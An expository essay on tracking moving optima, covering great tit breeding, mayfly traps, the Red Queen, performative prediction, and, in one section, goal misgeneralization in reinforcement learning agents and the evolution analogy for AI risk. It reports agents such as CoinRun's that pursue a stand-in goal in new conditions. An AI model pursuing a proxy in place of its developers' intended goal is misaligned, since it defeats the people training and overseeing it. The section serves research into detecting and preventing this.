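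For the Oxford great tits, the formula gives critical rates of 0.47 °C a year with phenotypic plasticity and 0.028 °C a year without it. Pagel and colleagues treated these rates with caution. Vedder and colleagues compared them with a forecast of 0.030 °C a year under high emissions. They used the date when caterpillars are most abundant to estimate how the best laying date shifts with temperature, which gave B = 5.30 days per degree, compared with b = 4.98.

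The gap of 0.32 days is smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the critical rate of 0.47 °C is very imprecise. A gap of 1.8 days, which is also consistent with the data, would lower the rate to 0.08 °C. But the rate falls below the forecast only if the gap exceeds about five days, and the birds would then hardly be responding. The conclusion that this population can follow the forecast warming is therefore much more certain than the critical rate, provided the response keeps working at higher temperatures.

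Birds with longer generations can withstand only slower warming. Vedder and colleagues cite a survey in which predators and other animals high in the food chain had advanced their seasonal timing only about half as fast as the plants and animals below them. If the great tits' response covered only half the shift in their prey's timing, their critical rate would be 0.057 °C a year. For a bird with the same genetic variance and selection, but a five-year generation and the growth rate typical of such species, it would be 0.022 °C a year, which is below the forecast rate of warming.

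### When the cue stops predicting

A great tit can't observe next month's caterpillars when she lays, so she relies on temperature as a cue. How strongly an animal should respond depends on how well the cue predicts the optimum. Let the cue and the optimum vary equally, with variance V and correlation ρ. As when an adapter predicts from the last optimum, the best response is ρ for each unit of the cue, which leaves a mean squared lag of (1 − ρ²)V. If the correlation then changes to ρ′ and the response stays the same, the mean squared lag becomes

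(1 + ρ² − 2ρρ′)V.

With ρ = 0.9, the responsive animal starts at 0.19V, while an animal that ignores the cue has V. If the correlation falls to 0.45, the responsive animal also has V, and if the correlation disappears, it has 1.81V. So responding is worse than doing nothing once the correlation drops below half its old value. The animal still reacts at once, but its rule is out of date because selection can revise it only over generations. Chevin and Bridle report that a response too strong or too weak for how predictable the environment is raises extinction risk, although a population may survive if the response evolves fast enough.

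In an evolutionary trap, a cue that used to lead animals to something useful now leads them to something harmful. Mayflies lay their eggs in water, which they find by the horizontally polarized light it reflects. Solar panels also reflect such light, and eggs laid on them die. Light reflected from water is typically 30–70% polarized, but in 2010 Gábor Horváth and colleagues found that light from solar panels was almost 100% polarized at some angles. Mayflies tried to lay eggs over the panels more often than over less polarizing surfaces, including water.

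Panels divided by white lines, which do not polarize light, were 10 to 26 times less attractive to insects than the same panels without the lines. This is good evidence that the insects respond to polarization and not to some other property of the panels. Before people made glass and asphalt, few dry surfaces reflected polarized light, so a preference for the most strongly polarized light did little harm. However, the tests measured attraction, not population survival, and a mayfly population may survive if few of its females come across a panel.

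Cues can also fail when two seasonal events move apart. Great tits feed their chicks on caterpillars, which are plentiful only briefly, and females must lay weeks before that peak. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a study by Phillip Gienapp and colleagues of a Dutch population that times its laying by spring temperature. The team predicted that the birds would increasingly miss the best laying date despite adjusting to temperature. Even under mild climate change, that date would move away from them at close to the fastest rate they could follow by evolving.

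Gienapp and colleagues also applied Chevin and colleagues' formula to the Dutch data and got the odd result that faster warming would help the birds survive, which they concluded was an artefact. The faster the climate warmed, the less well the average temperature from mid-March to mid-April predicted the best laying date. The formula assumes a fixed link between temperature and the optimum, so it is least reliable when that link is weakening.

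In Oxford, the link between spring temperature and the caterpillar peak showed no clear change over about 50 years. A mismatch doesn't necessarily shrink a population. According to Vedder and colleagues, timing strongly affects how many young an individual Dutch bird raises but hardly affects population growth. One possible reason is that when fewer chicks survive, those that do face less competition.

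### Is the human appetite a trap?

The human taste for sugar is a popular example of mismatch. According to an article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens, newborns innately prefer sweet substances and innately reject bitter ones, many of which are toxic. The usual argument is that sweetness once led people to scarce, energy-rich food, but the preference for it now makes them overeat because sugar is cheap.

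The inborn preference for sweetness is well established, but its evolutionary explanation is harder to test. Biologists measured the cue, the response and the food supply for great tits every year for decades, but there are no comparable records of how many children people with a strong or weak sweet tooth raised 50,000 years ago. Ancestral diets also differed widely between places, so it is easy to invent a past environment that explains almost any present habit.

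Ill health also doesn't necessarily reduce fitness. Diabetes in late middle age may shorten a person's life without reducing how many children they have, so it can be evidence that a preference harms people without being evidence that selection now acts against that preference.

Experiments can test how modern food affects appetite, but not why people evolved to respond that way. In 2019, Kevin Hall's team at the US National Institutes of Health fed 20 adults ultra-processed meals and minimally processed meals for two weeks each. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. The meals served on both diets contained the same amounts of sugar, fat and fibre, so a taste for sugar alone doesn't explain the difference. The result fits a broad version of the mismatch idea, in which modern food disrupts the signals that normally limit eating. It also fits explanations that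 don't involve ancestral diets, such as softer food being quicker to eat.

### Agents that learn a stand-in for the goal

AI researchers worry about a similar failure in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for results. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training, so the reward can't determine which the agent learns. The difference appears only when the agent enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

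In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this failure in several simple video games. In CoinRun, they trained an agent with a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. If the agent had got stuck instead, that would have been a failure of ability.

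The failure can be hard to see from the score alone. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent ran past coins that were not directly in its way. It still collected the coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which collected it in 55.5%.

More varied training largely solved the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level found coins placed anywhere.

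That amount of variety is not always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the stand-in require different behaviour. Agents given standard training pursued the stand-in until this share reached about 10% in two of the three maze games and about 1% in the third.

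They also proved that rare exceptions may have no effect. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the two goals differ in 1% of levels. An agent that fails completely in those levels loses at most 0.01 from its average score. If training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it can stop at this agent.

Their alternative is to train on the levels with the most regret, where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible score. In one game, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. An agent that always goes to that corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on such levels more and more often. In theory, an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't misgeneralize badly on any mix of the available levels.

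In practice, regret-based training was usually more robust. The best version worked well even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it was given the exact best possible score for every level. Developers normally have to estimate that score, and in the most complex game, poor estimates made the same method do worse than standard training. The method also requires a correct reward in the unusual levels and a way to generate them.

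Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when developers change the goal during training. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then gave 96 of them a second goal. Each agent then chose between two objects in 276 pairings. The agents had never faced such a choice, because every training maze held only one object.

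The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score every object, and these scores predicted which object the agent would pick more often in about 90% of the remaining pairings. After training on the second goal, agents also kept some preference for features of the first, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the agent learned less about the new feature. A preference can thus lag behind a change in the reward, much as a trait lags behind its optimum.

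Predicting which feature an agent will learn to follow is still hard. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. All these agents were small networks in simple games. The experiments therefore show that the failure is possible, but give little idea of how often it occurs in large language models, which developers train in several stages on far more varied data.

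### The argument from human evolution

Before these experiments, the main example of goal misgeneralization was the human species. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution a "base optimizer", a process that searches for systems that do well by some measure, and human brains "mesa-optimizers", systems that the search produced and that pursue goals of their own. The argument has four premises:

1. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of their genes they passed on, both directly and through relatives.
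2. It produced brains that pursue other things, such as food, sex and status, which used to go along with fitness.
3. In modern conditions, people pursue these things at the expense of fitness, for example by using contraception.
4. Training an AI system resembles evolution in the ways that matter, because it selects systems by their results and does not directly set their goals.

The modest conclusion is that a system trained for one goal may end up pursuing another. Hubinger and colleagues claim little more than this, and call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the comparison to argue that current training methods will not give a superhuman AI the goals its developers intend. Soares had earlier predicted a "sharp left turn", in which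 an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not.

The first premise is a simplification, because natural selection has no fixed target. Which traits spread depends on the local environment and on what other organisms do. Defenders of the argument answer that the target in reinforcement learning often moves too, especially when several agents learn together. The third premise is also less clear than it looks. Contraception lowers birth rates, but the human population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion now, so modern humans have not done badly at reproducing so far.

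Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the fourth premise. A deployed AI system is a trained network that meets new inputs, whereas a modern person's brain learns from birth in the modern world, not in the Stone Age. Pope therefore sees a modern human as a new training run in a new environment, and finds it unsurprising that it turns out differently.

Pope also attributes the sudden rise of human abilities to culture, which preserves some of what individuals learn. In most species, nearly all of that learning disappears when the individual dies. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Once human culture passed on even one ten-thousandth of what brains learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through genes. AI developers don't discard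 a billion steps of learning for each one they keep, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump from the same cause. He still thinks AI progress could accelerate sharply for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

The point about new training runs holds for what people learn, but less well for what they are born with. Newborns have a liking for sweetness that evolved in past environments, and they carry it into a new one, where it influences what they learn. The closest equivalent in AI is the reward that guides training. Developers write the reward themselves and can change it before the next run if it no longer fits, which nobody could do with the human sense of taste. Inborn preferences are therefore better evidence about badly chosen rewards than about an agent that learns the wrong goal from a good reward.

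Others reply that Pope asks too much of an analogy, because almost any historical comparison would fail if a known difference in mechanism were enough to dismiss it. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, one character argues that evolution is our only example of an outer search that produced general intelligence, and that its differences from gradient descent don't affect the lesson. But a single example can show only that something is possible, and the stronger conclusion depends on how often it happens.

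The evolutionary example is no longer needed to support the modest conclusion. Langosco and colleagues trained a network in one environment and ran it in another with no further training, which is the situation Pope says human history does not illustrate. The network pursued the wrong goal. A small change to the training levels often prevented this failure, which suggests it is not inevitable. None of the experiments tested a sudden jump in ability, so they neither support nor refute the prediction of a sharp left turn.

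Some critics think selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. Breeders choose both the conditions and the behaviour they reward, as AI developers do, and many breeds of dog are reliably friendly to people. However, breeders can select only on behaviour the animals show in the conditions they experience. Developers have the same problem with situations they can't reproduce in training, and regret-based training can't cover those situations either.

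## Environments that change in response to the adapter

An adapter's own progress can move the optimum. A parasite that becomes good at infecting the most common type of host makes that type rarer, and so loses part of its advantage. A spam filter that learns to block a phrase gives spammers a reason to stop using it.

The simple tracker needs one more term to include this. Let the optimum move by k per step on its own, and by another a units for every unit the adapter moves. The adapter moves sL per step, so

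L(t+1) = L(t) − sL(t) + k + asL(t) = [1 − s(1 − a)]L(t) + k.

For a between 0 and 1, the lag settles at k/(s(1 − a)). With s = 0.1 and k = 1, the lag is 10 if the optimum doesn't react (a = 0), 20 if a = 0.5 and 100 if a = 0.9. At a = 1, the optimum retreats exactly as far as the adapter advances. Even with k = 0, the lag then stays at its starting value, and a higher response rate only makes both the adapter and the optimum move faster.

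### The Red Queen

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species constantly change one another's environments by adapting. He had found in fossil records that the probability of extinction within a group of related organisms stays roughly constant. If a tenth of a group's genera die out in one period, about a tenth of the survivors die out in the next. Old genera are no safer than new ones, even though we would expect them to be if lineages became better adapted with time.

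Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which also evolve. When a predator becomes faster, its prey become less well adapted, even though they haven't changed. Each species therefore has to keep evolving just to stay as well adapted as it was. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

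In the moving-optimum model, this corresponds to a steady lag behind an optimum that rival species keep moving, which creates a steady risk of extinction. But the fossil data can't establish the cause, because physical disasters that kill well-adapted and badly adapted species alike would also make the risk independent of age. *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (rpg, 2010) says that later biologists have largely forgotten or superseded the details of Van Valen's paper, but that evolutionary geneticists took up the broader idea to explain why sex evolved. Sexual parents have genetically varied offspring, which are harder for fast-evolving parasites to infect.

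### Endless evolution or rest

In 1984 Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith asked whether coevolution would continue if the physical environment stopped changing. Their model follows the number of species in a community and their average lag load. When a species evolves, it lowers its own load but can raise the load of its competitors, predators and prey.

The equation above gives a simplified version if L is the average lag of all the species, a is the total lag that one unit of progress by one species causes in the others, and k = 0. If a is below 1, each round of evolution leaves less lag than the last, and the community stops evolving until the climate or another physical condition changes. If a is exactly 1, evolution continues at a constant rate. If a is above 1, the lag grows until species die out.

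Changes in the number of species can maintain an exact balance, even though such a balance seems unlikely. A large lag drives some species extinct, which leaves the survivors with fewer rivals and lowers a. When the lag is small, new species can settle and raise a again. A community can therefore end up in either state, depending on how strongly its species affect one another.

An arms race can escalate endlessly only if more of a trait is always better and the trait has no upper limit. If greater speed requires longer legs that break more easily, predators and prey eventually stop getting faster, except in bursts when a species evolves a way around this trade-off. *Running with the Red Queen*, a review of such conflicts, notes that an arms race can also end with the extinction of one side, or turn into cycles when the harm from extreme traits outweighs their benefit.

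Evolution can also continue without escalation. Suppose that each parasite type can infect only the matching host type. Parasites that infect the most common host type spread, that host type becomes rarer, and a previously rare one becomes common. The matching parasites increase after a delay, so host and parasite types keep cycling between rare and common.

These cycles may be fragile. Gokhale, Papkou and colleagues (2013), in *Lotka–Volterra dynamics kills the Red Queen*, modelled hosts and parasites whose numbers rise and fall as they affect each other, instead of assuming infinite or constant populations. In their model, chance soon left only one gene variant in the population, which ended the cycles. New mutations or migrants would have to restore the variety before the cycles could start again.

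### Parasites from the past and the future

Biologists can test whether a parasite is following its host by exposing hosts to parasites from earlier and later times. In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007) did this with the water flea *Daphnia magna* and *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that castrates it. Both leave dormant stages that can survive in pond mud for decades.

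The team took two mud cores from a Belgian pond and cut them into layers two centimetres thick, each covering about two to four years. They hatched water fleas from each layer and exposed them to parasites from the layer below (the past), the same layer and the layer above (the future). On average, past parasites infected 55% of the water fleas, contemporary ones 65% and future ones 57%.

In an arms race that only escalates, later parasites should infect any host better than earlier ones do. Experiments published in 2002 and 2003 found this pattern in a virus that infects the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Viruses from a host's future were more infective than those from its own time. In the pond, parasites instead lost their advantage over a host type within a few years, presumably because they had adapted to the types that replaced it.

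The evidence is moderately strong. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than future ones in 11, but the overall effect was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The effect was clearer in the first core, where the team tested three parasite samples per layer. In the second core, the team tested one sample per layer and found no significant overall effect. Parasite samples vary a good deal, so a single one may not represent its layer.

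The experiment shows that the parasites followed their hosts within a few years, but it can't measure their lag, because each sediment layer mixes 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. In the study's simulation, parasites from the hosts' near future were the most infective, as expected if parasites trail their hosts. Averaging over 11 generations hid this delay and reproduced the pattern from the pond, where parasites did best against hosts of their own time.

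Infectivity showed no trend across the layers, so the parasites' evolution brought them no lasting gain in it. Virulence did increase, with more recent parasites producing more spores and reducing their hosts' fertility more. One trait of a parasite can therefore fluctuate while another changes steadily in one direction.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied the same problem in machine learning. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers often treat the resulting change in the data as ordinary drift and retrain the model, but the new model's predictions then change the data again.

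One number is enough to show when this process settles. Suppose a navigation app predicts that a road will take x minutes. A longer prediction sends drivers elsewhere and makes the road faster, so the actual time is ax + b, with a negative. If the app retrains fully on the resulting data, its next prediction is

x(t+1) = ax(t) + b.

The prediction that comes true when the app makes it is x* = b/(1 − a). Subtracting x* from both sides gives

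x(t+1) − x* = a(x(t) − x*).

Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance from x* by a. The predictions settle if a is between −1 and 1. In the table, b is set so that x* is always 30 minutes.

| Prediction, in minutes | Weak reaction, a = −0.5 | Equal reaction, a = −1 | Strong reaction, a = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| After 1 retraining | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| After 2 | 32.5 | 40 | 44.4 |
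| After 3 | 28.8 | 20 | 12.7 |
| After 4 | 30.6 | 40 | 50.7 |

A real road has a minimum travel time, so the growing swings in the last column would eventually become a cycle.

Slower retraining can prevent the swings. If the app in the last column moves only halfway to the new optimum each time (a response rate of 0.5), its predictions go from 40 to 29, then to 30.1, and settle at 30. Full retraining (a response rate of 1) fails here because it treats the drivers' reaction as if it were permanent.

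In the bank's case, a is positive. If a = 0.5 and b = 5, predicting a default risk of 5% leads to an actual risk of 7.5%, predicting 7.5% leads to 8.75%, and the predictions rise toward 10%. If a is above 1, the predictions move further from x* each time, and smaller steps only slow this down. At a = 1, as Cutler and colleagues point out, no stable prediction exists unless b is zero.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version for models with many parameters. Let ε be the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. Let β limit how fast the slope of the error changes with the data or the model, and let μ be the error's minimum curvature. Retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/μ, so it settles if

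ε < μ/β.

For the squared error in the traffic example, β = μ and ε is the size of a, which gives the same condition as before.

A stable point may not exist if the environment reacts abruptly to predictions. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so with repeated retraining the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that scored 18,357 people from a real credit dataset. The simulated applicants could change three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly but never settled when they reacted strongly. Retraining with single gradient steps also settled under weak reactions, even though none of the tested settings met the condition that guarantees this. The condition is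 therefore stricter than necessary in practice. But the researchers chose how the applicants would react, so a bank can't use the simulation to predict how strongly its own customers will react.

### A stable model may not be the best one

The lag is zero at the stable point because the model is the best one for the data it causes. Another model may still have a lower error because it causes data that are easier to predict.

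To put numbers on one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, suppose the chance of an event is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the event then happens 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% raises the chance to only 77%, so it is wrong by more than six percentage points. Yet its expected squared error is slightly lower than the stable forecast's (0.183 compared with 0.188), because the outcome has become less uncertain.

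A model can therefore lower its error after deployment by influencing people as well as by predicting them. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable model and the one with the lowest error are close together if the data change little in response to deployment. When the data change a lot, the developer has to decide whether a lower error justifies the influence that produces it.

### Data that react and also drift

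Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the app, such as new housing. Cutler and colleagues extended their tracking bound to data that react to the deployed model and also drift on their own. The learner follows a moving stable point, and μ − γ replaces the curvature μ in the bound, where γ is the most that the slope of the error can change when the deployed model changes by one unit. The result requires γ to be smaller than μ.

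A reaction half as strong as this limit, γ = μ/2, doubles the noise term in the bound and can raise the lag term sixteenfold, because the same outside drift moves the stable point twice as far and the learner closes the gap half as fast. In the simple tracker with s = 0.1, k = 1 and a = 0.5, the distance from the stable point is 40 instead of 10, so its square is 16 times as large.

The bound covers the worst case, in which the optimum moves away from the learner. If the data react so that the optimum moves toward the learner, the lag can be shorter. With a = −0.5, the tracker settles 6.7 units behind its current optimum, compared with 10 when the data don't react.

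### Opponents and writers who learn

Fraud detection fits this theory less well. Perdomo and colleagues list it as an example of performative prediction, since fraudsters change their methods to get past the system in use. But the proofs in their paper assume that the same model always produces the same data. A fraudster who has already beaten a model will probably beat it faster the second time, so a stable point may not remain stable.

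Such opponents also make a short window risky, even though it suits fast drift. If a filter forgets an old trick that has become rare, spammers can use it again, much as a rare host type spreads once few parasites can infect it.

Academic writers appear to have reacted to the detection of machine-written text. Early in 2024, researchers pointed out that ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta counted words in the abstracts of scientific preprints and found that "delve" became markedly less common soon afterwards. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but attracts less suspicion, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta suggest that some writers had begun to select or edit the model's output. Newer models may also have used "delve" less often, so writers' adaptation may not explain the whole drop. Either way,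 a detector that relied on "delve" would have missed more and more machine-written text.

Machine-written text also changes the data for later models. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on two of their three collections of web text and found that the estimated share of machine-written text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. Suppose a share p of a new model's training text comes from its predecessor and the rest from people writing now. If the new model averages the two, it is a tracker with a response rate of 1 − p. At p = 0.5, it lags twice as far behind a steady change in human language as it would without machine-written text. Rare expressions may also disappear. A phrase that occurs once in a million documents has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million, and a successor trained only on that sample may never learn it. Developers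 therefore need a continuing supply of human writing to replace what such samples lose.
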